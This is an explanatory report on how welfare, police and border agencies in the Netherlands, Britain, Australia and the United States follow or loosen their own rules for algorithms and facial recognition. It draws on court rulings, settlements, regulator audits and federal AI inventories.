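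Other agencies had skipped the second step. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam's officials said they had never run code to test whether their model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

Amsterdam's tests showed that the first version was biased, so the city changed the model, partly by adjusting the weight given to different past cases in its training data. The revised model did better on the old records. But some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

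A bias correction can work on old records and fail on new applicants. Developers adjust the model until its errors are spread evenly across groups in the training data. If the next applicants differ in age, household type or work history, the errors may become uneven again, perhaps against a different group. A short pilot may also include too few people to show whether this has happened. If the model wrongly flags 30 of 300 women and 20 of 300 men, the error rates are 10% and 6.7%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

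Amsterdam treated the remaining bias in Smart Check as a reason to stop, even though a person was due to check every application the system marked. The DWP, by contrast, counts safeguards in favour of its own model. Amsterdam recognised in practice that unfair selection harms people before any reviewer sees their files.

### Why Amsterdam's rule held

Part of the explanation must be that Smart Check was only a pilot. No large caseload depended on it yet, and staff could go back to handling every application in the usual way. A city that had used the tool for five years might have cut the posts of the people who knew the old procedure. But Robodebt had a pilot too, and Human Services went ahead even though the results pointed to mass errors.

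Australia's cabinet committee approved the scheme, and the budget counted its savings, before Human Services ran its pilots. A manager who then recommended stopping would have had to explain a budget shortfall. Amsterdam had said publicly that it would decide after its pilot, so everybody knew it might stop. The city had also chosen a test it could fail, whereas Human Services counted completed reviews and money saved, so a wrong debt looked like a success until somebody challenged it.

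The two governments also faced different outside pressures. In 2020 a Dutch court had ruled against SyRI, a national system for profiling possible welfare fraudsters, so officials in Amsterdam knew that a biased tool could bring them political and legal trouble. In Australia ministers faced pressure to look tough on claimants, and Morrison had promised in January 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

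Amsterdam's officials and critics still disagree about what the Smart Check pilot showed. Paul de Koning, who worked on it for the city, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more open welfare system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, saw a risk to claimants' rights that no technical adjustment could remove, according to an investigation republished by 1619 Education. Ending the pilot did not make the city's decisions fair. The model was trained on records of past cases, so some of its bias may have come from choices caseworkers made without software, and the city went back to relying on their judgement.

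## What do courts, settlements and regulators add?

Amsterdam's officials had seen a court end a similar system. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch public bodies pool data such as housing, benefits and debt records, and picked out people with a high risk of fraud. Campaign groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life, mainly because nobody outside government could check how the model chose people. The government shut the system down and did not appeal. But the ruling covered only SyRI, and Rotterdam went on scoring welfare claimants with its own model until 2021. In 2024 parliament passed a law on data sharing between public bodies that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

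Six months after the Dutch ruling, British judges issued a narrower one. They found that a police force's own rules were too vague and left the police to write better ones.

### Whom to look for, and where

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's live facial recognition cameras twice, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was on neither watchlist. In a pilot of about 50 deployments, the force may have scanned 500,000 faces, looking for 400 to 800 people each time, according to the official summary of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

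The main ground in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) concerned the police force's own documents. The judges went through them one by one to find out whom officers could put on a watchlist and where they could place the cameras.

On the first question, the force's privacy impact assessment listed people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three groups as objective, but the last could cover anyone who interested the police. A second assessment left that group out, so the force's documents were inconsistent. Under the force's operating procedure, staff were to consider the size of the list and the quality of the images. These factors help them choose photographs but do not limit whom they may look for.

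On the second question, the force's lawyer could offer little more than a sentence saying that officers had used the cameras at "all event types", from concerts to indoor arenas. The judges answered that this described past use and did not limit future use. Nothing required officers to have reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be where the cameras were used.

South Wales Police lost its case even though nobody had shown that its officers broke its rules. The rules were so loose that officers could hardly break them, so an audit that checked only for compliance would have found little wrong. Karen Yeung similarly complained that the Met's definition of serious crime was too loose to constrain officers.

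Bridges also won on two other points. The force had written its data protection assessment on the mistaken basis that the cameras did not infringe privacy rights, and it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges saw no clear evidence of bias, but the law required the force to check. Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor.

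The remedy was therefore a better policy, which the court declined to design. It accepted that a force's published policies can count as "law", but only if they limit officers' discretion enough, so a force needs a clear rule of its own to use the cameras lawfully.

South Wales Police did not appeal, and it changed its practice. Under the old procedure an inspector could approve some deployments, but by 2023 the force left that decision to an assistant chief constable. The College of Policing's guidance and the National Physical Laboratory's tests then addressed the court's other complaints. This is good evidence that a court can make an agency tighten its written rules, but not that officers then followed them. The ruling also did not limit how often forces could use the cameras.

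### The challenge to London's policy

In April 2026 the High Court considered the same two questions about the Met's policy and found that it covered both. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The other was Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who argued that the cameras discourage people from protesting. They claimed that the policy left officers too free to choose where, why and against whom to use live facial recognition, but not that the technology is unlawful in principle.

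The summary of the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) sets out how the judges reached their decision.

1. Officers may deploy the cameras only in the three situations that the policy defines, such as at crime hotspots.
2. Detailed criteria limit who may go on the watchlist in each case.
3. The Met identifies crime hotspots from crime data, intelligence and "operational experience". The claimants called the last of these a matter of opinion. The judges read it as the collective, evidence-based knowledge of the force, "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of a single officer.
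4. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it would deter people from lawful protest.
5. Human rights law allows police discretion, as long as clear rules prevent arbitrary decisions. How broad a power is does not settle whether it is lawful.

The fifth step matters most for self-imposed rules. The policy may open a large part of London to the cameras, but the court can accept a clear rule that permits a great deal and reject a vague one that permits less. The Met's hotspot test is clearer than a list of event types. The force divides London into a grid of hexagons and scores each on three years of crime data to find its hotspots (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*). William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, spends most of the article on questions the court left undecided.

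The court did not decide whether the Met needs the cameras or whether the categories on its watchlists are justified, because the claimants did not argue either point. It declined to consider whether the policy could cover permanent cameras like those in Croydon, calling that "speculation". It also did not rule on whether officers follow the policy, which was outside the case. The claimants argued that two watchlists of identical size suggested the Met had reused one list in different places. The judges accepted that this may have happened, but treated it as a question about how officers apply the policy. Reusing a list on the same day might still comply with the rule that officers compile each list within 24 hours of a deployment, but it would be harder to reconcile with choosing people to suit each location.

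The Met also benefited from timing. The court considered only the policy that the force adopted in September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson, so it did not rule on the version in force that day. The challenge may have encouraged the Met to improve the text, though the force also reviews its documents every year. The policy before the court was already due for replacement, as the Met said on its website that it expected to publish updated documents by March 2026, a month before the judgment.

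The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said the court had found "our use of Live Facial Recognition is lawful", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. His claim is broader than the decision, which concerned the clarity of a document. The force has since extended its use of the cameras. In June it announced plans for fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

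Thompson and Carlo said they planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (2026), and Big Brother Watch is asking the public to support them (*Facial recognition fight*). Unless the Court of Appeal disagrees with the High Court, a force that copies the structure of the Met's policy has a good chance of surviving a similar challenge.

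### Detroit before and after its settlement

A settlement can affect daily police work more than either British ruling, because the person who sued can negotiate over the practices that harmed him. Detroit police bought face recognition software in 2017 and used it for about two years without a policy approved by the Board of Police Commissioners, their civilian oversight body. In September 2019 the board approved one that limited searches to suspects in violent crimes and home invasions, banned scanning live video, and required officers to treat a match as a lead.

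Robert Williams's case, over the watches stolen from a shop, began before the 2019 policy took effect. In March 2019 the Michigan State Police matched him from an old driving licence photograph. They warned in their report that the match was a lead and did not amount to probable cause. A Detroit detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams. In January 2020, four months after the new policy took effect, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The policy would have barred the original search, since shoplifting is not a violent crime, but it did not require anyone to recheck a warrant based on a search done before it took effect.

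The policy was fully in force when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking in February 2023. A facial recognition search of petrol station footage had produced her name, and the victim then picked her eight-year-old arrest photograph from a line-up. She spent about 11 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case a month later. The rules allowed the search because robbery is a violent crime. The rule about leads again failed at the line-up, which gave the detective a witness identification between the match and the arrest, as had happened in the cases of Christopher Gatlin in St Louis and Trevis Williams in New York.

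Detroit's police chief tightened the procedure in August 2023, after Woodruff sued. He said detectives would no longer put pictures from a face search into line-ups, and two captains would review warrants in cases involving the technology. The department could have reversed both changes. In June 2024 the city settled with Williams for $300,000 and accepted conditions it cannot drop on its own.

| | Policy of 2019 | Settlement of 2024 |
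|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Officers had to treat a match as a lead | Officers may not arrest on a match alone, or on a match plus a line-up that follows directly from it |
| Line-ups | Detectives could put the matched person in one | Detectives first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime |
| Training | Aimed mainly at the examiners who run searches | Covers officers too, including the higher error rates for people of colour |
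| Old cases | No review | The police must audit warrants obtained with face searches since 2017 |
| Who can enforce it | The police and their civilian board | A federal court, for four years |

The line-up clause is the most valuable because a witness who picks the face the software has already picked adds little. Detectives must find other evidence linking the suspect to the crime, such as a phone record or fingerprint, before they show anyone the face, so the line-up can no longer be the only support for the match. Ann Arbor or Chicago could adopt the same clause without a lawsuit, but in Detroit, Williams's lawyers can take the city back to court if officers ignore it, at least until 2028.

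Detroit's police have run fewer face searches since the settlement, though they had never run many. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the department averaged about 125 a year, based on the weekly reports it gives its civilian board. The NYPD's specialist section ran roughly 200 times as many in 2025, while New York has about 13 times as many people. Detroit allows face searches only for serious crimes, which probably explains much of the difference.

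Fewer searches may or may not mean that officers are keeping the rule. In a hypothetical example, 125 searches a year used to lead to 25 arrests, ten of them without independent evidence, and searches then fell to 50.

| Invented figures | Before | After, if officers break the rule as often | After, if officers mostly keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 125 | 50 | 50 |
| Arrests that follow a match | 25 | 10 | 10 |
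| Arrests without independent evidence | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Share of arrests that break the rule | 40% | 40% | 10% |

In both cases fewer people face a badly founded arrest, which is a benefit. The number of searches is also the same in both, but only the last column shows officers following the rule better. The fall could have other causes. Detectives may avoid the tool because the paperwork has grown, which would also lose them some true leads. Crime has fallen too. Detroit recorded 252 homicides in 2023 and 203 in 2024, and with fewer violent crimes officers have fewer occasions for a permitted search. Some searches may also have moved to other agencies. The state police ran the search that led to Williams, and a count of Detroit's own searches would miss others like it.

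The audit of old warrants requires someone to open each file and look for independent evidence, and the department must tell prosecutors about arrests that had none. Repeating the audit on warrants issued since June 2024 would show whether the share without independent evidence had dropped. Without that check, the settlement is strong evidence that outside pressure produces better rules, but weaker evidence that it changes what detectives do.

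### The Information Commissioner's audits

A regulator can inspect an agency without waiting for someone to suffer harm and sue. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which had supported Bridges in court, later made police face recognition a priority and began auditing forces. It told Computer Weekly that a report on the lessons for all forces would appear in spring 2026.

The report came out on 18 August. Winson reports in a legal news article, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*, that the ICO had made 107 recommendations to five forces in England and Wales, and that the forces accepted or partly accepted all of them. Compliance was "inconsistent overall". Forces needed clearer senior oversight and better training. They had to keep proper records of what personal information they used and whom they shared it with, take images for retrospective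 searches from appropriate sources, delete them on time, and check their systems for accuracy and bias.

That is an average of about 21 recommendations a force. Despite the perfect acceptance rate, accepting a recommendation commits a force to little until somebody returns to check, and "partly accepted" may hide a refusal to make the most demanding changes. A data protection audit also has limited reach. The ICO's list covers records, training and retention, and a force could satisfy every point while its detectives still arrested people on the basis of a match and a line-up. The police inspectorate's own inspection came closer to examining this problem and found that some officers relied too heavily on matches.

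The Met, which uses live cameras more than any other British force, was not among the five. It reportedly asked the ICO to postpone its audit. A force may have good reasons to ask, such as a pending court case or a policy under revision, but a regulator that usually arranges audits by agreement gives agencies some say over when they are audited. By the time the result appeared in November 2026, the Met had finished its Croydon pilot, used the cameras at a protest and won in the High Court.

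The ICO made 29 recommendations to the Met, about a third more than the average for the other five. The higher count may reflect the Met's bigger operation, which gives auditors more to examine, rather than worse practice. In the same week, the force began a trial of face matching on phones, in which 100 officers can photograph suspects without their consent and search about a million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), a newsletter that summarised a report in The Independent.

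The ICO sometimes had the most influence before its audits began. Essex Police, for example, found the risk of bias itself and paused its cameras before its audit. A count of recommendations doesn't include such pauses, so the total of 107 may understate what the audits achieved.

The regulator has stronger powers, which it used against the Met in another matter. Muncaster (2026) reported on 15 October 2026, in *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*, that the ICO had issued the force with a reprimand and an enforcement notice, a legal order that can lead to a fine if ignored. The case concerned Auror, a platform on which shops share CCTV footage and reports of theft. The Met had never approved it, but officers and staff opened around 500 accounts between March 2023 and September 2024 and used 375 of them. In the last nine months of that period they uploaded personal details of 179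 people, including three children, according to Heaton (2026) in *Free to use, never approved*, a post on an advisory firm's blog.

The police accounts were free, shops encouraged officers to join, and the platform gave them quick access to footage. The Met says the officers acted in good faith, and they probably did. Operational pressure usually works this way. Hundreds of people took a convenient shortcut, and for 18 months the force's approval process did not stop them. The ICO's order came two years after the period it covers. It can still prevent a repeat, and other forces will have noticed it, but it came too late to do much for a person whose details went onto the platform in 2024.

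### Advice that New York's police could refuse

New York's police inspector general can investigate the NYPD and must publish reports. The police commissioner must answer each report in writing within 90 days but does not have to accept its recommendations. The 2022 report on the POST Act and a later one on help with civil immigration enforcement made 22 recommendations in total. The NYPD rejected 14, all concerning the POST Act, and accepted at most eight.

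The difference between the two reports probably reflects what each recommended. The immigration recommendations helped the department comply with city laws that already bound it. The 2022 recommendations would have made it disclose more about its surveillance tools and audit its face recognition, which it was free to decide for itself. Recommendations that an agency can refuse tend to fail when they would limit its discretion, because it gives up more by accepting a new limit than by agreeing to follow existing law better.

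The NYPD rejected the inspector general's advice, but the advice fed into the stronger POST Act of 2025, which led the department to tighten its face recognition policy. This took more than two years and depended on councillors who were willing to act.

### Laws that legislators loosened

Rules imposed on agencies from outside do not always last, even when they are laws. Several American bans on face recognition were short-lived. New Orleans reversed most of its ban after two years. Virginia's lasted one year. From July 2021, local police departments there could not use the technology unless the legislature specifically authorised it. In 2022, with police support, legislators replaced the ban with a list of permitted uses that took effect that July.

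The new Virginia law is looser than a ban but stricter than most police policies. Software must find the right person at least 98% of the time in federal tests. Police may not cite a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause, although a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence. Police also may not use the software to follow an identified person through public places in real time. Departments must publish figures on their searches every year, and an operator who breaks the department's policy commits a misdemeanour. The familiar rule that a match is only a lead now has legal force in Virginia when a magistrate decides on an arrest. A detective could still follow a match with a tainted line-up, as in Detroit, so the law only reduces the problem.

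San Francisco's voters loosened their city's rules themselves. In 2019 the city became the first in the US to ban its own agencies from using face recognition, in an ordinance that also required the elected Board of Supervisors to approve a policy before any department acquired new surveillance technology. In March 2024 about 54% of voters backed Proposition E, which the mayor had put on the ballot while crime was a leading issue. It lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they bring a policy to the board. The board may therefore not review a tool until it is in routine use, when officers have come to rely on it and can show arrests. Critics also feared that the measure would let police get around the face recognition ban.

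Even before the vote, the ban had not fully stopped San Francisco officers from seeking face searches. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that they had asked other agencies to run such searches at least five times since 2019.

These reversals weaken the claim that only a ban is enough, because the pressure that wears down a police rule can also move a legislature. But they happened in public, whereas the chiefs loosened their threshold for the Police National Database in private. Everyone in Virginia could read the bill that ended the ban and see who voted for it, and San Franciscans decided the question themselves. Legislators can rarely loosen a law in private, and in Virginia the public argument also produced safeguards that the old ban had not needed.

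### The statute that Britain has promised

The British government now says it wants police face recognition to rest on a statute. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office promised a response within 12 weeks. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026 and the response came on 4 November, almost 38 weeks later.

The Home Office plan would go beyond the current rules by giving the police and other authorised bodies specific powers and duties, and by merging existing oversight roles into one body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. Police would have to use technology that independent testers had checked for bias by age, gender and race. A watchdog able to seek an injunction would clearly improve on the ICO's advisory audits, although the Home Office says injunctions are for "extreme cases".

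The law would also limit where police can use the cameras, the question on which South Wales Police lost in 2020. Officers could use face recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This condition is close to the one the Court of Appeal found missing, but weaker, since the judges spoke of reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the list *would* be present.

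The condition restrains police less as the watchlist gets longer. Suppose each person on a list has a one in 10,000 chance of passing a particular camera on a given day. With 800 names, about the most that South Wales Police used in its pilot, the chance that at least one of them passes is 8%. With 10,000 names, close to the number the Met once used at Oxford Circus, it is 63%. With a long enough list, an officer can honestly believe that someone on it could pass a camera almost anywhere. To restrict the police, the law would also need to limit the list or require some reason to expect particular people.

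William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November and asked how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a given use of the technology works, and which safeguards will go in the Act and which in a code of practice. The choice between the Act and a code matters because Parliament has to pass a new law to change an Act, while ministers can usually revise a code with much less debate. A threshold or a watchlist limit in a code would therefore be easier to relax when police complain that it prevents arrests.

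Ministers plan to put the framework in a Police Reform Bill, which would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). They had not laid the Bill before Parliament when Webster wrote. The government also wants to consult the new watchdog when it writes the code, so the detailed rules are likely to arrive only after the Bill has passed and the watchdog has staff.

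## What government-wide checks say about how often rules are kept

The watchdog that British ministers have promised could choose a police force to inspect without waiting for a complaint. Courts and reporters usually learn of a rule because somebody broke it and somebody else noticed, so the cases of Christopher Gatlin, Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software show how rules fail but not how often.

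The number of breaches reporters uncover doesn't show how often agencies keep their rules unless we also know what share of all breaches the reporters found. Suppose 1,000 agencies each have one rule and reporters uncover 20 breaches. If reporters found every breach, 98% of the agencies kept their rule. If they found only one in 40, 20% did. Estimating the rate requires listing the agencies or systems first, then checking all of them or a random sample. The Washington Post started from a list of police departments, but most of them did not supply usable records.

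Auditors and researchers in the Netherlands and the United States have also started their checks from lists. Their results relate to three questions that people often confuse.

- Does a rule exist? Anyone can usually check this on the agency's website.
- Did the agency do the paperwork? Somebody has to read the risk assessment, the register entry or the log.
- Did staff follow the rule in their work? Somebody has to open a sample of individual cases.

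Most checks cover only the paperwork, because reading a website takes minutes while reading a case file may take hours. An agency can do well on paperwork even when its staff don't follow a rule, as New York's inspector general found in one police division's facial recognition searches.

### Two Dutch checks

The Netherlands Court of Audit went further than most because it examined working systems. In 2021 it consulted many government organisations on the minimum requirements any algorithm should meet, since the government had no list of them. It then used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms at nine organisations and tested each one. Six did not meet the requirements, according to its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

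The nine algorithms in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) included tools that send traffic fines to the right address, check whether a foreign national has already registered in the country, and take partly automatic decisions on housing benefit. Two in three failed the audit, but this is not a national rate, because the auditors chose the algorithms for their risk. Even if they had picked the nine at random, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 30% and 93%.

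The auditors also saw drawbacks to dropping a tool. The Social Insurance Bank, a benefits agency, had stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets. Staff then had to do more of the work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An agency that fails an audit may have to choose between continuing to use a flawed tool and having a backlog of work.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. They had published only 5%, or about 22 systems, in the national Algorithm Register. Many of the rest were experiments, but DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that 120 systems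 were in regular use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, nearly 100 systems in regular use were missing from the register.

The police were among the heaviest users of AI in the survey. The auditors relied on what organisations told them, and concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because a higher risk class brings more duties under the EU's AI Act. Van Noordt (2024), in a presentation for the Court of Audit, quoted one organisation that had labelled its simpler tools "minimal" risk without a formal assessment. Once it did the real classification, the organisation said, "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems". The 2024 survey can't show whether Dutch agencies had improved since 2022, because the two checks used different samples and tests.

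### American inventories

In 2020 President Trump ordered US agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Most American checks rely on these lists, called inventories.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 23 large civilian agencies. Three reported no AI uses. Of the other 20, five gave complete information for every use and 15 gave information with gaps or errors, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

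GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, only three agencies had carried out any, completing four in total (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). All four were already complete by July 2024. GAO counted one of them as complete because President Biden had issued an executive order that met it, but President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) received three of the recommendations. GAO still found gaps in the newer inventory that DHS sent it in 2024. In a separate review of the department's AI for cybersecurity, GAO found two entries in the inventory, and officials admitted that one of them was not AI.

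Agencies did much better when they only had to publish a plan. Fifty-five released a compliance plan or a written statement about their use of AI, according to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Of the 24 largest agencies, 19 met the deadline and the other five were only weeks late. The plans varied greatly in detail, and they show only what agencies promised to do.

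### The rules for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, now sets the main AI safeguards for federal agencies. Its April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced a Biden-era memo but kept many of its requirements. Under the new memo, an AI use is "high-impact" when an agency treats the tool's output as "a principal basis" for decisions that have a legal, binding or otherwise important effect on somebody's rights or safety.

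For each such use, the agency must:

- test the tool before deployment and assess its impact;
- monitor it for harm;
- train the staff who use it, keep a person overseeing it and build in fail-safes;
- offer a consistent way to appeal, and let users give feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do all this or stop using the tool. OMB wrote these rules, so an agency can't change them. But each agency decides which of its tools the rules cover, which gives it much of the freedom it has with rules it writes itself.

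OMB also lets an agency waive a safeguard for one system in one context if the agency determines that the safeguard would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". The agency must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly. Agencies can also set a stricter test. The National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, according to the National Law Review.

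A waiver loosens a rule and leaves a record, so outsiders can count waivers and challenge them. If agencies use the waiver process when they cannot meet the rules, the number of waivers should show how often this happens.

### What agencies did by the deadline

The trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about the federal deadline for managing AI risks, and compared their answers with their updated inventories. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that agencies dealt with the deadline in several ways, and that almost no agency reported a waiver.

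| What the agency did | Example | Do the full safeguards still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in the safeguard record | Veterans Affairs, for 90 high-impact uses | Yes |
| Changed the label to "not high-impact" | Energy, for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a laboratory | No |
| Retired the tool | State, for one pilot | No |
| Waived one safeguard | Energy, for a document search tool at Los Alamos | Not the waived one |
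| Published nothing new | Justice and Homeland Security, among others | Yes |

Some agencies' statements did not match their own records. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact tool had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring and that nobody had completed an independent review. The departments with the most police and border tools had published no update. Before the deadline, FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that some Justice Department agencies had not finished their assessments and described the work as in progress.

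Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the widest count. It analyses the 2025 inventories of 41 agencies, which list about 3,600 uses of AI, including 445 that agencies labelled high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact tools in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies began publishing the inventories in January, so the figure mostly shows how things stood before the deadline. It is probably lower now, since Veterans Affairs alone has filled in 90 records. The figure counts missing information, so it may include tools that agencies tested without reporting the tests.

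Brookings could match 207 uses that agencies had put in the riskier category in 2024 with entries for 2025. Agencies kept the high-impact label for 175 of them and dropped it for 32, including nine Justice Department law enforcement tools. One of the nine helps FBI field offices sort threats. So relabelling did not remove most of these tools from the safeguards, but some police tools did leave the category.

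Reclassifying tools also distorts compliance rates. If a department has ten high-impact tools and six have every safeguard, its rate is 60%. If it reclassifies the other four, its rate rises to 100%, even though staff still use the same ten tools with the same gaps. Some reclassifications are reasonable, because an office assistant such as Copilot rarely decides anybody's rights, but outsiders need to know the reasons to tell a correction from an evasion. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies presumed another 110 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. Counting those would make the high-impact category about a quarter larger.

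### One plate reader, three answers

ICE's inventory entry for its License Plate Capture and Analysis tool, which went into operation in September 2025, shows how the three questions can have different answers for the same tool. DHS published an updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new inventory with the January version.

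| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a rule exist? | Yes, in full, because ICE listed the tool as high-impact and deployed | Only in part, because ICE now called it a pilot |
| Did ICE do the paperwork? | Every safeguard field read "in progress" | ICE had deleted the contents of those fields |
| Did staff follow safeguards in practice? | Unknown | Unknown |

OMB exempts pilots from the full requirements if they are limited in scale and duration, but still asks agencies to apply the safeguards to them "where practicable". ICE did not explain why a tool that had been operating for months had become a pilot again. The department now lists one fewer deployed high-impact tool with unfinished safeguards. Neither inventory records whether officers check a plate before they stop a driver.

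Other changes in the July inventory were mixed. CBP downgraded an app that travellers use to verify their identity, gave no reason and removed the safeguard details it had published. But DHS raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE retired Hurricane Score, a tool used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. It did not say whether the new rules were the reason.

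Three months later, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reported that GAO had checked the department's January inventory in February and found the required information. The two checks may have applied different tests, which could explain why this result seems to contradict Brookings'. An auditor looking for empty fields could accept "in progress" as an answer, while a researcher looking for safeguards would count it as a gap. GAO did not test whether any tool worked. The inventory's entry for Mobile Fortify states that monitoring is sufficient but gives no monitoring results.

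The DHS list was also incomplete. The same EconoTimes article cites the department's inspector general's count of 66 AI uses that staff had recorded internally but left out of the public list without a formal justification. The inspector general also found that DHS had no formal process to review and validate the data, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Lawfare, using records that campaign groups obtained through a lawsuit, reported that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when only 23 appeared in the public inventory. A compliance rate based on the public list would have left out nearly half of ICE's tools.

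### Human review as a way out of the rules

Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades Brookings found by saying the tool was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policy, told FedScoop that this test is hard to apply because high-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the tool is part of the decision at all.

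In an earlier inventory, DHS listed 39 AI uses that affected rights or safety. Just Security, a law and policy journal, found that the department seemed to have left out many other tools on the grounds that a tool did not affect rights if a human reviewed its output. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) criticised the same reasoning in the current inventory. Froude writes as a critic of the department, and works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that has obtained records on DHS surveillance.

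ELITE, a tool Palantir built for ICE, is an example. DHS says the tool only extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and that officers check each lead before acting. Froude describes it as an app that agents use to map potential deportation targets in an area. Both descriptions can be true. An officer may verify every address on the map and still never look at a street the tool left blank. Similarly, British caseworkers see only the claims a model refers to them.

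OMB requires human oversight, testing and an appeal process for high-impact tools. If an agency's promise of human review takes a tool out of that category, none of these requirements applies, and nobody has to show that the review catches mistakes. Ben Green predicted something close to this, that a promise of oversight would excuse agencies from justifying the tool. Brookings counted 86 law enforcement uses of AI at DHS, 35 of which the department had classified as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The other 51 fall outside the full safeguards, although some may well be harmless.

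DHS has since given itself broader power to waive its own AI rules. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that a revised directive on the department's use of AI, which took effect in September 2026, kept the ban on improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals. But it let the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the officer can issue waivers without independent review, without telling Congress or the public, and without an expiry date.

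The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's safeguards should still bind DHS, but this protects people only where OMB has its own rule. There is no public evidence that the chief AI officer has issued a waiver. If DHS does not publish its waivers, future auditors could find the ban still in the directive and have no way of knowing that the department had suspended it for a particular tool.

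### Who has checked what staff do?

The checks differ in what they started from and in the question they can answer.

| Check | Starting list | Question it answers | Police, welfare or border systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022 | 9 algorithms chosen for risk | Does the system meet basic requirements? | Welfare and migration |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024 | 70 organisations, 433 systems | Did organisations say they had done the paperwork? | Police |
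| GAO, 2023 | 23 agencies | Is the inventory complete and accurate? | DHS and others |
| Stanford HAI | 24 largest agencies | Does a plan exist? | DHS and Justice |
| Brookings, 2026 | 41 agencies, about 3,600 uses | Did agencies report the safeguards? | DHS, Justice and Social Security |

None of the checks measured how often caseworkers or officers followed a rule in individual cases. The best such count is still the New York inspector general's, which covers one division of one police force. The 2022 Dutch audit tested systems directly, but a system can meet basic requirements even if a tired reviewer approves whatever it suggests.

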